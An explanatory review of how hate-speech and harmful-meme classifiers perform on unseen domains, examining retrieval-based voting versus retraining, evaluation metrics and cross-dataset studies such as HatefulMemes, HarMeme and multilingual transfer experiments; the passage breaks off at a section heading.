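# Hate-speech classifiers on unseen kinds of content: retrieval as an alternative to retraining

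## What the classifiers do, and what "unseen" and "without retraining" mean

A hate-speech classifier is a program that estimates whether a post, comment or meme is hateful. Social media companies need such programs because keyword filters catch profanity but miss subtler hate, and human moderators and user reports cannot keep up with the volume (Yin and Zubiaga's 2021 review, *Towards generalisable hate speech detection*).

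To build most classifiers, people label thousands of posts as hateful or benign, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. The trained classifier tends to work well on similar posts and noticeably worse on others, such as hate against a different group or hate about this month's news. The usual remedy is to label new posts and train again. Some researchers have instead proposed leaving the trained model unchanged and keeping a database of labelled examples beside it. The system classifies each new item by the labels of the most similar examples, so people can update it by adding examples to the database. It is hard to establish whether such a system handles new content better than an ordinary classifier, because in many experiments the database contains labelled examples of the new content, while the classifiers it is compared with never received any.

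### Encoder, embedding and head

A modern classifier has two parts. The encoder turns a post or meme into a list of numbers, the embedding, often several hundred or a thousand long. Developers first train the encoder on large amounts of general text or images, so that items with similar content get similar lists. The classification head is a small final layer that turns the embedding into a decision. Usually it is a logistic regression, which multiplies each number in the embedding by a weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into the range from 0 to 1. For an embedding g, weights w and a constant b, the score is

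p = σ(w·g + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

If p exceeds a threshold, commonly 0.5, the output is "hateful".

Training adjusts the weights to lower the average of a penalty called the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p for a hateful item and −log(1 − p) for a benign one. The penalty for a hateful post is 0.11 if its score is 0.9 and 2.3 if its score is 0.1, so the largest penalties come from confident mistakes. Training goes through the labelled examples many times, changing the weights a little each time. The encoder is "frozen" if only the head's weights change. Changing the encoder's weights as well is called fine-tuning, which Yin and Zubiaga describe as the general approach for text models built on BERT, a widely used pretrained encoder.

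Classifying memes requires an encoder that handles picture and caption together. *Improving Hateful Meme Detection through Retrieval-Guided Contrastive Learning* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents RGCL, a system built on CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions. RGCL keeps CLIP frozen, fuses its image and text embeddings, passes the result through a small trainable network, and classifies the resulting embedding with a logistic-regression head. The same embedding can also be used to search a database of labelled memes, where the nearest matches vote on the answer. *Robust Adaptation of Large Multimodal Models for Retrieval Augmented Hateful Meme Detection* (Mei, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a successor, RA-HMD, whose encoder is a large multimodal model (a language model that also takes images). The same model can classify a meme by generating the word "hateful"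 or "benign", through a logistic-regression head, or by a nearest-neighbour vote.

A classifier can therefore fail on new content for two reasons. The encoder may give hateful and benign items of the new kind nearly the same embedding, or the embeddings may separate them but the head's weights set a decision boundary that suits only the old content. Replacing the head with a vote can fix only the second problem, unless the developers also train the encoder differently, as they do in both of these systems.

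### What can change

A classifier's source domain is the kind of content in its training set, and its target domain is the different kind it later has to judge. Yin and Zubiaga report that studies usually trace the differences between hate-speech datasets to the search terms used to collect them, their topics, their label definitions and their platforms. Domains can also differ in language and format. The examples below concern the people of Northby, a fictional town.

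| What changes | Source domain | Target domain |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted group | "People from Northby are lazy." | "People from Southby are lazy." |
| Topic or event | Jeers at Northby people during a football final | Posts that blame Northby people for a water shortage |
| Style, explicit or implicit | "People from Northby are lazy." | "A Northby man once finished a job. It made the papers." |
| Platform | Full sentences under a newspaper article | "northby ppl smh" in a game's chat window |
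| Language | "People from Northby are lazy." | "La gente de Northby es vaga." |
| Format | A written joke about slow Northby people | A photograph of a snail with the caption "Northby express" |
| Definition of hate | Labellers mark a joke about the Northby mayor's naps as benign | Labellers with a wider rule mark the same joke as harmful |

In every row but the last, the content changes, and a good enough encoder might recognise an old insult in a new form. In the last row, the definition changes, so the same item now has a different correct label. No encoder can work out the new rule from the old labels, so somebody has to supply it, either as labelled examples or as a written policy.

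Definitions of hate speech vary. Yin and Zubiaga define it as an attack on a group, or on a person as a member of that group, based on identity. Offensive language is a much wider category, and a personal attack may have nothing to do with the victim's identity. Researchers use datasets with any of these labels in the same cross-dataset tests, where they train a classifier on one labelled dataset and test it on another.

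### HatefulMemes and HarMeme

Two collections of memes carry much of the evidence on retrieval, and they disagree about what to look for.

HatefulMemes comes from Facebook's AI group. In *The Hateful Memes Challenge*, Kiela, Firooz and colleagues (2020) define hate speech as an attack on people based on characteristics such as ethnicity, religion, sex or disability. An attack can be violent or dehumanising speech, a statement of inferiority, or a call for exclusion. Mocking a hate crime also counts, but ridiculing a famous person counts only if it is based on one of these characteristics. Race and religion are the most common targets in the sample the researchers analysed, and gender and disability are much less common.

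The memes are synthetic. Annotators took real ones from public social media groups in the United States, threw out those containing slurs, and rebuilt the rest with licensed stock photographs. For each hateful meme, they then looked for a minimal change to the picture or caption that would make it harmless. Kiela and colleagues give a mild example, in which the caption "love the way you smell today" is mean over a photograph of a skunk but harmless over one of roses. Changing the caption to a plain remark about how skunks smell also makes the skunk meme harmless. These harmless versions, called "benign confounders", make up 40% of the test set. They stop a classifier from succeeding on the words alone or the picture alone. They are also a hard test for retrieval, since the database item most similar to a harmless meme may be its hateful version. Trained annotators reached 84.7% accuracy on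 the test set, compared with 69.5% for the best of the original baseline models.

HarMeme is a collection of 3,544 real memes about COVID-19, many of them political. Pramanick, Dimitrov and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Harmful Memes and Their Targets*, gathered them from Google Image Search and public Instagram groups, with search phrases such as "Trump Not Wearing Mask Memes". Annotators marked each meme as harmless, partially harmful or very harmful, and later studies usually merge the two harmful grades. (The dataset became Harm-C in *MOMENTA* (2021), which added a companion set on US politics, Harm-P. Many papers keep the old name.)

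"Harmful" here covers anything that could hurt a person, an organisation, a community or society, including by defamation. Pramanick and colleagues state that a harmful meme need not be hateful, and give the example of one that likens American news channels to China's. Of the 1,249 harmful memes in the set, 582 target an individual, typically a celebrity or politician, and only 327 target a community, the category closest to the protected groups of HatefulMemes. *Read as You See* (2025) includes guidelines for language models under which satire or caricature of a politician's statements and policies can be harmful even without a slur or explicit hate.

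Mei and colleagues write in the RGCL paper that HarMeme and HatefulMemes both use Facebook's definition of hate speech, but this does not match the definition given by HarMeme's creators. The paper's main transfer test, from HarMeme to HatefulMemes, therefore changes the meaning of the label as well as the topic, the typical target and how the memes were created. For example, "Trump" is the most characteristic word of the partially harmful memes in HarMeme, and Pramanick and colleagues found that their best model labelled a harmless meme as very harmful, with Trump's face contributing to the error. In HatefulMemes, "Trump" is among the ten most frequent words in the random non-hateful memes, so a classifier that had learned from HarMeme to associate the word with harm would be relying on a misleading cue.

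### What "unseen" and "without retraining" cover

Researchers usually test a classifier by training it on part of a dataset and testing it on the rest. The test items are unseen, but they are the same kind of content as the training items. HatefulMemes has official splits named "unseen", made for a competition. According to *A Multimodal Framework for the Detection of Hateful Memes* (2020), they contain further hateful memes and confounders, some of them chosen because a particular model got them wrong. These splits are harder, but they still belong to the same dataset. "Unseen" has another sense in retrieval papers. In the RGCL paper, Mei and colleagues describe a system that detects hatefulness "based on data unseen in training". In this sense, a meme is unseen if no weight update used it, even if its label is in the retrieval database.

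"Without retraining" is looser still. Suppose a moderation team has a classifier trained on pandemic memes and now faces memes about religion and race. The phrase can describe any of three arrangements:

- (a) No target labels and no weight updates. The team applies the old system as it stands. It may use the old head or a vote among stored pandemic memes, but all its information about what counts as hateful comes from the source domain.
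- (b) Target labels in the database and no weight updates. People label a batch of the new memes, the old encoder turns them into embeddings, and the team stores these with their labels. The nearest stored memes then vote on each incoming one.
- (c) Target labels used to refit a small head. The team takes the same new labels and the same frozen encoder, and fits a fresh logistic regression. With an embedding of 1,024 numbers, the size in RA-HMD, that means setting 1,025 values, a job of seconds. The large model stays as it was.

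The RGCL paper contains both (a) and (b). Mei and colleagues trained on HarMeme and tested on HatefulMemes, once with HarMeme's training memes in the database and once with HatefulMemes' own, and they present the two together as transfer to an unseen domain without retraining. In the RA-HMD paper they call their setting "low-resource", meaning that the model gets no weight updates in the new domain and relies only on labelled examples at the time of use. Those examples come from the target dataset's training split, which holds 8,500 labelled memes for HatefulMemes and 3,013 for HarMeme, so a "low-resource" setting can still have many labels.

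Arrangements (a) and (b) measure different things. With no target labels, an experiment measures whether what a system learned from old content holds for new content, and the fair comparison for a vote is a head trained on the same source examples. Once target labels are in the database, the experiment measures how well the system uses new labels, and the fair comparison is a head refitted on those same labels, as in (c), or a model fine-tuned on them. If a vote among thousands of labelled target memes beats a head trained on none of them, the most likely explanation is that labels help, which is already accepted.

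For models of this size, avoiding retraining saves little work, because labelling takes far longer than training and a retrieval database needs labels as much as a refitted head does. Mei and colleagues report that RGCL trains in under 30 minutes on a single graphics processor. Pramanick and colleagues report that three annotators labelled each meme, each taking about 8.5 minutes, which comes to nearly 1,300 hours for HarMeme's training split, although their annotators also identified targets and a platform's moderators may well be faster. Retrieval does let a team add or delete a single example with immediate effect or, as Mei and colleagues suggest, keep several databases for audiences with different sensitivities.

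### How the studies keep score

For example, a classifier might score ten posts, three hateful and seven benign. It gives the hateful posts 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and the benign posts 0.7, 0.4, 0.2, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1. With a threshold of 0.5, it flags two of the three hateful posts and wrongly flags one benign post.

Accuracy is the share of correct answers, here 8 of 10, or 80%. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a program that always answers "benign" would get 70%. That baseline is called the majority-class accuracy.

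A high macro-F1 is harder to get by ignoring the rarer class. Precision is the share of flagged posts that are hateful (2 of 3), and recall is the share of hateful posts that the classifier flags (2 of 3). F1 is their harmonic mean, 0.67. The same calculation for the benign class gives 0.86, and macro-F1 is the average of the two, 0.76. The program that always answers "benign" gets 0 for the hateful class and 0.82 for the benign class, so its macro-F1 is 0.41.

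AUC does not depend on the threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post has a higher score than a randomly chosen benign one. There are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs, and the hateful post scores higher in 18 of them, so the AUC is 86%, compared with 50% for guessing.

When a classifier moves to a new domain, its accuracy and macro-F1 can fall even if its AUC doesn't. Suppose every score in the example is halved because unfamiliar content makes the classifier less confident. The ranking is unchanged, so the AUC stays at 86%. But no post now reaches the 0.5 threshold, so accuracy falls to the 70% floor and macro-F1 to 0.41. When AUC is good but accuracy is poor, the cause is therefore often a misplaced threshold, which a few labels from the new domain might fix.

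The baseline accuracy from always choosing the most common label also differs between the two meme datasets. It is 50% on HatefulMemes, where half the test set is hateful. HarMeme's test set has 230 harmless memes and 124 harmful ones, so always answering "harmless" gives an accuracy of just under 65% and a macro-F1 of about 39%. An accuracy of 65% is therefore a modest improvement over the baseline on HatefulMemes but almost none on HarMeme.

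## Cross-dataset tests: how much performance is lost

Yin and Zubiaga's review compares cross-dataset tests that several groups ran on text classifiers between 2018 and 2020. In one study, two neural networks lost more than 30 points of macro-F1 when they were trained on one Twitter hate-speech dataset and tested on another. In a second study, two leading models of the time lost about 30 points.

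Some of that second loss was an artefact of mistakes in the original tests. One model's developers had extracted features from the training and test posts together. The other model's developers had duplicated posts from the rarer class before splitting the data, so copies of the same post could end up in both the training and test sets. Both mistakes inflate the score on the original dataset, which makes the later drop look larger.

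For BERT, the review reports losses of 2 to 30 points. These figures come from an experiment by Swamy, Jamatia and Gambäck (2019) in *Studying Generalisability Across Abusive Language Detection Datasets*. They fine-tuned a BERT model on each of four Twitter datasets, merged the labels into "abusive" and "benign", and tested every model on held-out posts from all four. The table gives macro-F1 in percent. Three datasets are named after their creators, and the fourth, OLID, is a collection of offensive tweets from a 2019 competition.

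| Trained on | Tested on Waseem and Hovy | Tested on Davidson | Tested on Founta | Tested on OLID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy | 87.6 | 53.0 | 58.2 | 59.8 |
| Davidson | 69.3 | 93.5 | 91.6 | 68.5 |
| Founta | 60.5 | 75.6 | 93.4 | 74.5 |
| OLID | 62.7 | 73.1 | 91.6 | 77.4 |

Each column compares four models on the same posts. The model trained on the target dataset always does best, averaging 88, compared with 70 for the models trained on other datasets. Measured this way, the losses range from 2 to 41 points, a wider range than in the review.

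A cross-dataset score is hard to interpret without a reference model trained on the target dataset. The OLID model scores 91.6 on Founta's test set, 1.8 points below a model trained on Founta's posts, which reaches 93.4. Compared with the OLID model's 77.4 on its own test set, the same score would look like a gain of 14 points, because Founta's posts are easier to classify under this labelling. Some of the recent meme studies don't have a reference model.

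Classifiers often lose performance on a new dataset, but not always. Yin and Zubiaga describe one case in which a BERT model trained on a different dataset outperformed one trained on the target dataset itself. The researchers attributed this to the outside dataset's better annotation and larger size.

### Content and labels change together

The worst result in the table is 53.0, for the Waseem and Hovy model on Davidson's posts. Its accuracy there is 56%, while labelling every post abusive would give 83%. But the two datasets label different things, so a model trained mainly to detect sexism was tested mainly on offensive language. Waseem and Hovy labelled racism and sexism, and by the time Swamy and colleagues downloaded the tweets, deletions had left 2,910 sexist ones and only 17 racist ones. In Davidson's dataset, 93% of the tweets that count as abusive are labelled "offensive language"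 rather than "hate speech".

Some labels are also plainly wrong. Swamy and colleagues cite an earlier finding that annotators marked 2,161 tweets in Davidson's dataset as offensive or hateful because of a single word. The tweets were in African American English, and the writers were using the word as a friendly in-group term. A model that understood those tweets correctly would score lower.

A drop in performance between two datasets combines the effects of differences in the posts, the labelling rules, the share of abusive posts and the annotators' errors. Researchers therefore cannot tell from the drop how much of the loss a better classifier could recover. To measure the effect of content alone, they would have to change the content and keep the labelling fixed.

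Toraman, Şahinuç and Yilmaz (2022), in *Large-Scale Hate Speech Detection with Cross-Domain Transfer*, came close to this. They collected 100,000 tweets in English and 100,000 in Turkish, split equally among religion, gender, race, politics and sports. All the tweets came from the same platform and roughly the same 14 months. One pool of 20 annotators, working from one set of guidelines, marked each tweet as hateful, offensive or normal. Toraman and colleagues then fine-tuned a BERT model on one topic and tested it on another. They report the recovery ratio,

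recovery(S, T) = M(S, T) / M(T, T),

where M(S, T) is the score on target topic T of a model trained on source topic S. A ratio of 100% means that training on the wrong topic cost nothing.

Models tested on a topic they weren't trained on kept an average of 96% of same-topic performance in English and 92% in Turkish. Models trained and tested on the same topic had F1 scores of 0.80 to 0.85 in English and 0.75 to 0.80 in Turkish, so changing the topic lowered F1 by about three points in English and six in Turkish. In English, gender was the hardest topic for models trained on other topics. A model trained on tweets about politics scored about 0.71 on gender, compared with 0.80 for the model trained on gender. The worst Turkish result was for a model trained on sports and tested on politics, where F1 fell from 0.77 to about 0.64.

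These losses are far smaller than most of those in the BERT table, which suggests that much of a typical cross-dataset drop comes from something other than topic. But they may understate the effect of topic, for two reasons. First, Toraman and colleagues assigned topics by keyword, so a tweet about women's football might count as sports and still resemble the gender tweets. Second, they used weighted F1, in which each class counts in proportion to its size. Only 7% of the English tweets are hateful, and a program that always answered "normal" would score about 0.52. A model could therefore miss most of the hateful tweets on a new topic and lose only a few points. In Turkish, where 28% of tweets are hateful, missing them lowers the score more, and the measured loss is larger.

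Toraman and colleagues also tested two models from other teams on the same English tweets. HateXplain, a BERT model fine-tuned on a different dataset with the same three classes, scored 0.769, compared with 0.816 for a BERT model trained on these tweets. HateBERT, which its developers trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities, scored 0.485 on a two-class version of the task, compared with 0.862. Toraman and colleagues suspect that the move from Reddit to Twitter caused this drop. But always answering "normal" would score higher than 0.485, so unfamiliar content is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

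### A benchmark with almost no loss

*LLMs and Finetuning* (Nasir, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) reports hardly any drop with larger language models. For each of nine text datasets, the researchers used embeddings from LLaMA and Vicuna, two language models with 7 billion parameters each, to train a small classifier on 2,000 posts, then tested it on the other eight datasets. The best F1 score for each target dataset ranged from 0.95 to 1.0.

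These scores are too high to rely on. Each is the best result for its target, not an average over source datasets. Some of the language models had already been fine-tuned on 1,000 posts from each of the nine datasets, including the target. Nasir and colleagues also disclose that reviewers objected to overlapping training and test sets and found the scores implausible, and that within three months software updates had left them unable to reproduce their own results. The best cross-dataset score on Toraman's dataset, one of the nine, is 0.993, but human annotators' agreement on its English tweets was 0.395, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Nasir and colleagues used a filtered two-class version, which may be easier, but it is hard to believe that a model trained on another dataset could predict such noisy labels almost perfectly.

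The paper describes a 2018 study in which Karan and Šnajder trained simple linear classifiers on nine datasets of abusive language and saw F1 fall by half on outside data. Combining data from two domains helped on six of the nine datasets. Karan and Šnajder concluded that a classifier needs at least some training data from the target dataset to do well on it. If they are right, a useful test of a retrieval database is whether it makes better use of those target labels than training does.

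### Fourteen languages

In the largest recent test, *When Does Hate Transfer?*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) fine-tuned a separate model on hate-speech data in each of 14 languages, from Turkish and Urdu to Korean and Chinese, and tested every model on all 14. To keep the comparison fair, they cut each of the larger datasets to about 10,000 posts, half of them hateful. They ran the test with three multilingual models, LLaMA-3-8B, Gemma-3-4B and Gemma-4-4B.

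The LLaMA models had macro-F1 scores from 75 (Korean and Chinese) to 96 (English) when tested on the language of their training data. Gemma-4, the newest of the three models, averaged 88 in the full results when the training and test languages were the same and 55 when they differed. Most of the test sets are close to balanced, and random guessing on a balanced set scores about 50. Of the 182 pairs of different languages, 71 score below 50.

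Some language pairs do much better. A Gemma-4 model trained on Urdu scores 84 on Hindi, the same as the model trained on Hindi, and 80 on Bengali, compared with 78 for the Bengali model. English and Spanish models score 83 on each other's test sets. But a model trained on Bengali scores only 35 on French. Bokaei and colleagues found that, of the factors they measured, similarity between the languages best predicted transfer, with a rank correlation of 0.46.

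Without any fine-tuning, the instruction-following version of Gemma-4 averages 65 over the 14 languages when asked to classify the posts, 10 points better than the average model fine-tuned on a language other than the one being tested. Fine-tuning on a poorly matched source can apparently hurt performance, and adding more sources doesn't reliably fix this. When Bokaei and colleagues trained one LLaMA model on all 14 languages together, its English score rose from 96 to 98, but Persian fell from 80 to 64 and Malay from 78 to 62.

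Bokaei and colleagues got a more hopeful result when they grouped languages that transferred well to one another, trained on all but one language in a group, and tested on the one left out. With no Spanish training data, a model trained on English, French and German scored 94 on Spanish, compared with 90 for the model trained on Spanish itself. If this holds up, some domains need no target labels. But it is hard to reconcile with the paper's other results, in which training on English alone gives 74 on Spanish and training on German alone gives 68. The comparison scores are also inconsistent. Models that had seen no Hindi or no Bengali scored 83 and 73 on those languages, which is better than the Hindi and Bengali models score in this experiment (80 and 70) but worse than they score in the main results (85 and 79). Somebody should repeat the experiment before anyone builds on it.

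Differences in labelling are again mixed up with differences in content. Bokaei and colleagues kept each dataset's own "hate" label and counted everything else as benign, including posts that annotators had marked as merely offensive. The Urdu dataset's definition of hate includes profanity and vulgar language, while the Turkish one requires a threat, incitement or targeting based on an identifying trait. One Malay post labelled hateful complains that cars squeeze motorcycles off the road. A model trained on English hate speech that called this post benign would be marked wrong, though probably not because it understood Malay poorly. Bokaei and colleagues list annotation differences among the study's limitations.

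### Memes across topics and cultures

Meme classifiers show similar losses, though in experiments with fewer controls. In *Small Cues, Big Consequences*, Sharma and Patil (2026) introduce MemePIVOT, a classifier that takes frozen CLIP embeddings and matches individual words of the caption to regions of the picture. They trained it and three earlier systems on PrideMM, a collection of 5,063 memes about the LGBTQ+ movement, and tested all four on HatefulMemes. None received any labels from HatefulMemes.

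| System | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MemePIVOT | 61.1% | 62.9% | 63.6% |
| ISSUES | 58.0% | 60.2% | 59.4% |
| MemeCLIP | 57.8% | 59.9% | 58.8% |
| HarMDetect | 54.6% | 58.6% | 57.1% |

On HatefulMemes, all four systems have an accuracy close to the 50% that guessing would give. MemePIVOT leads by three points of accuracy, which Sharma and Patil take as evidence that its way of representing memes transfers, but on PrideMM's own test set it has an accuracy of 76.9% and an AUC of 84%. AUC is also low on HatefulMemes, so moving the threshold would not make these systems work well there.

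It is unclear how much of this is due to the change of domain, since Sharma and Patil don't report results for the same systems trained on HatefulMemes. That dataset is hard even for models trained on it, because it includes harmless near-copies of hateful memes. Sharma and Patil say the task is defined the same way in both datasets, since both have a yes-or-no label for hate. However, HarMeme and HatefulMemes also looked similar from their descriptions, and their labels turned out to mean different things.

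Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, compared memes in Arabic, Bengali, English, German, Italian and Spanish. People in each language community made the memes, except for the English ones, which came from HatefulMemes. The researchers fine-tuned two specialised meme classifiers, PromptHate and Pro-Cap, on each language in turn. PromptHate did well when the test language was close to the training language, as with Spanish and Italian, but its performance collapsed when the two were distant.

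General-purpose models with no fine-tuning were steadier but not especially good. Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted in English without examples, scored a macro-F1 of 76 on Arabic, 68 on Italian, 65 on English and Spanish, 63 on German and 61 on Bengali. GPT-4o mini averaged 62 over the six. Wang and colleagues see a bias towards Western norms in such models. The scores alone are weak evidence for that, because Gemini did better on the Arabic memes than on the English ones, though the datasets aren't equally difficult. Only 13% of the Arabic memes are hateful, the German set has 179 memes, and the Spanish set has a third label for "inappropriate content". Wang and colleagues kept each dataset's own labels and say that their results measure agreement with local definitions, not with a universal standard.

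Their translation experiment is better controlled because they changed only the language of the captions, using Google Translate, and kept the same pictures and labels. Scores fell for all the general-purpose models. Even here, the original label does not always fit the translated meme. One Arabic meme jokes about a quarrel between a couple, with a line that means roughly "you've put me off dating". The translation is "You made me hate girls". A model can easily take this for hatred of women, and so might a person who saw only the English caption.

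### FBHM, and a repair with 500 labelled memes

In *FBHM*, Bhaskar, Rizwan and colleagues (2026) built a test set to expose models' weaknesses. They started with 500 base memes, each using one of 25 techniques, such as sarcasm, coded spelling or a hostile message phrased as sympathy. Some techniques are harmless, such as quoting a hateful remark to condemn it. They then made ten versions of each base meme, changing only the group it is about, which gave 5,000 memes. They set aside 500 of these (all the versions of 50 base memes) for adapting models and used the other 4,500 as the test set.

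Two-thirds of the test memes are hateful, so always answering "hateful" gives an accuracy of 66.7% and a macro-F1 of 40%. Flipping a coin gives a macro-F1 of about 49%. The table shows the macro-F1, in percent, of three open models with 8 to 12 billion parameters after fine-tuning on HatefulMemes.

| Model | HatefulMemes | FBHM | FBHM after steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 74.1 | 45.5 | 74.5 |
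| InternVL-3.5 | 73.1 | 45.4 | 56.6 |
| Pixtral | 54.3 | 41.4 | 58.8 |

Qwen-3 and InternVL-3.5 did reasonably well on HatefulMemes but no better than chance on FBHM, and Pixtral did poorly on both. Fine-tuning Qwen-3 on HatefulMemes raised its score on that dataset from 68 to 74 but left its FBHM score at 46. GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5 mini, two commercial models that were not fine-tuned, scored 52 and 50 on FBHM. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026.

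Bhaskar and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the quirks of particular datasets instead of how to reason about memes. That is possible, but they also chose techniques that models were known to mishandle, so FBHM would probably be hard even for a model trained on many similar memes. They had too few memes to train such a model, so there is no reference score to compare the results with.

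Their repair, called learnable steering vectors, leaves the model's weights alone. A large model processes its input in a series of layers, each of which produces a list of numbers called a hidden state. The method adds a fixed vector to the hidden state at every layer:

h′ₗ = hₗ + c · αₗ · vₗ

Here hₗ is the original hidden state at layer l, vₗ is the added vector, αₗ is a learned strength for that layer, and c is an overall strength, which stays at 1 during training. The vectors and learned strengths total about 131,000 numbers, compared with 8 billion in the model. Bhaskar and colleagues train them on the 500 labelled memes with a two-part loss. The first part pulls the steered model's answer towards the one the unsteered model gives when its prompt contains 32 labelled examples. The second, with half the weight, is the cross-entropy loss on the correct label.

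Steering raised the Qwen-3 model's score from 45.5 to 74.5, with an accuracy of 78%, above the 66.7% baseline. The other two models in the table improved by 11 and 17 points. The steered models also kept most of their performance on HatefulMemes, but the researchers chose the steering strength, c, separately for each dataset. A moderation team would therefore need to know which kind of meme it was looking at before setting c.

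The 500 memes cover the same 25 techniques and ten target groups as the test set, so the steered model had labelled examples of the kind of content it was tested on. In that respect the experiment resembles a retrieval system with target labels in its database. But the labels alone were not enough, because the Qwen-3 model scored only 49 when Bhaskar and colleagues put 32 of the labelled memes in its prompt. The first part of the steering loss rewards imitating answers of that quality, so most of the improvement probably comes from the second part, which uses the correct labels directly.

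Bhaskar and colleagues also used the 500 memes for a light form of fine-tuning, which trains small add-on modules called adapters. The Qwen-3 model scored only 46, which is surprisingly weak for a method trained on the same labels as steering. Oddly, after the adapter step, all three versions of Qwen-3 (one fine-tuned on HatefulMemes, one on a dataset of misogynistic memes, one on neither) have nearly the same scores on every test set, close to those of the version with no fine-tuning. The adapters may not have been added to the fine-tuned models as intended. They did not try a logistic-regression head or a nearest-neighbour vote on the 500 memes, so their results don't show whether a simpler use of the same labels would have done as well as steering.

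## Diagnostic studies: why performance falls

A classifier can perform worse on a new dataset for several reasons, and cross-dataset tests don't separate them. Other experiments try to, for example by deleting certain words or rewriting posts while keeping their meaning.

### Topics and authors

Hate speech is rare. *Detection of Abusive Language* (Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer, 2019) cites an estimate that 0.1% to 3% of tweets are abusive. A random sample would contain too few examples to learn from, so dataset creators look for abuse where they expect to find it. In the six datasets the paper compares, between 10% and 58% of posts are abusive.

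FastText, a simple text classifier, generally did worse when trained on datasets where fewer of the abusive posts contained an openly abusive word. Its macro-F1 was 88 on a set of Wikipedia comments, where 77% of the abusive posts contained such a word, and 70 on a set of Facebook posts, where 33% did. The Waseem and Hovy tweets were an exception, with a macro-F1 of 80.5 even though only 44% of the abusive tweets contained such a word.

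The explanation was that Waseem and Hovy's search terms had brought in many sexist remarks about women as football commentators. As a result, "commentator", "football" and "announcer" were among the words most strongly associated with abuse. Wiegand and colleagues ran the trained classifier on 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70% of them, although at most 5% were abusive. Removing 25 topic words from the dataset lowered macro-F1 from 80.5 to 74.7. This drop probably understates the problem, because the researchers looked for topic words only among the 100 words most strongly associated with abuse.

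In the same dataset, one account wrote 99% of the racist tweets, and two accounts wrote more than 70% of the sexist ones. A classifier that never sees account names can still learn an author's favourite subjects and phrases. Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2019), in *Hate Speech Detection is Not as Easy as You May Think*, calculated that a program able to recognise only two accounts would get a macro-F1 of 87.

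Arango and colleagues then retested two leading models. After they corrected errors in the original tests, the models had macro-F1 scores of 73.1 and 79.6. When they split the tweets so that no account appeared in both the training and test sets, the scores fell to 43.9 and 34.9. One model found 15% of the hateful tweets and the other 4%. The scores fell even though the second test had two classes instead of three (racist, sexist and neither), which should have made it easier. But because one account wrote nearly all the racist tweets, splitting the tweets by account also separated them by subject. The experiment therefore shows that the models relied on having seen other tweets from the same accounts, but not whether they had learned the users' style or their topics.

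Arango and colleagues also tried to fix the problem by keeping at most 250 tweets per account in each class and adding hateful tweets from Davidson's dataset. They tested the retrained models on a third dataset, about immigrants and women. F1 for the hateful class rose from 21 to 53 for one model and from 22 to 62 for the other. However, 42% of the test tweets are hateful, so flagging every tweet would give an F1 of 59. Macro-F1 rose much less, by four and seven points. The models changed mainly by flagging more tweets, and the added dataset may explain some of the improvement.

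### Slurs, identity terms and a new targeted group

The name of a group can mislead a classifier in the same way as "football". In one of the datasets that Wiegand and colleagues examined, almost 80% of the 256 mentions of the word "Jew" are in abusive posts. In another, common Arabic first names are strongly associated with abuse. A classifier trained on such data may flag a harmless post because of the people it mentions, and may miss hate against a group that is rarely attacked in the training data.

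In *Tad*, Xi and Singh (2024) studied what happens when the targeted group changes. They used HateXplain, a collection of Twitter and Gab posts that annotators labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. They sorted posts by whether they concerned ethnicity, religion or sexual orientation, and trained a logistic regression on words and short phrases for each category. They then applied SHAP, a method that divides a prediction among the words that contributed to it.

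The ten most influential words differed greatly between categories. The religion list is mostly words for Muslims, most of them slurs, while the sexual-orientation list includes "gay", "queer" and several slurs. No word appears in all three lists. A classifier that relies on such words has few useful cues when the targeted group changes.

Xi and Singh measured the drop in performance with stronger models. The table shows the macro-F1, in percent, of HateBERT, a BERT model further trained on Reddit posts.

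| Test category | Trained on the same category | Trained on the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 69.4 | 55.7 |
| Religion | 61.6 | 52.2 |
| Sexual orientation | 60.7 | 48.0 |

The losses are 9 to 14 points, even though the researchers used some posts from the test category to tune the models in the right-hand column. A lack of training data doesn't explain the result for religion, because the religion model had about 760 training posts, while the other two categories together contain about 5,000.

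All the posts come from one dataset with one set of labelling rules, so a change in the definition of hate speech is unlikely to have caused the loss. Some of the loss may come from differences in the proportion of hateful posts, which ranges from 54% for ethnicity to 18% for sexual orientation. Toraman and colleagues measured a smaller loss across English topics, but they used a score that gave little weight to hateful posts.

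### Implicit hate

A post can express contempt for a group without using a slur. In *Implicitly abusive language*, Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Eder (2021) argue that existing datasets are poorly designed for teaching classifiers to recognise such posts. If classifiers mainly learn slurs, a classifier trained on explicit hate would probably miss implicit hate.

In *Causality Guided Representation Learning for Cross-Style Hate Speech Detection*, Zhao, Patwa and colleagues (2026) trained models on explicit hate and tested them on implicit hate, then did the reverse, using four datasets. On one of these, AbuseEval, the BERT model trained on explicit hate had a recall of 1.00 and a precision of 0.14. Three similar models had the same scores, which suggests that all four flagged nearly every post. Zhao and colleagues see this as evidence that the models rely on surface wording, but the threshold or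 the mix of classes in training could also explain it.

In the reverse test, BERT models trained on implicit hate missed about half of the explicit hate in two datasets, even though explicit hate is supposed to be easier to detect. In the other two datasets, they missed 23% and 12%.

To isolate the effect of style, Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 rewrite 1,000 explicitly hateful tweets in an implicit style. They kept the 375 rewrites that human checkers judged to preserve the original meaning and targeted group. When trained only on explicit hate, HateBERT had a macro-F1 of 0.56 on the rewrites, and CADET, the researchers' own system, had 0.76. CADET's training penalises changes in its output when the style changes but the intent doesn't. This is good evidence that training can reduce dependence on style. However, all the rewrites are hateful, so the test can detect missed hate but not false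 alarms.

### Known phrases in new combinations

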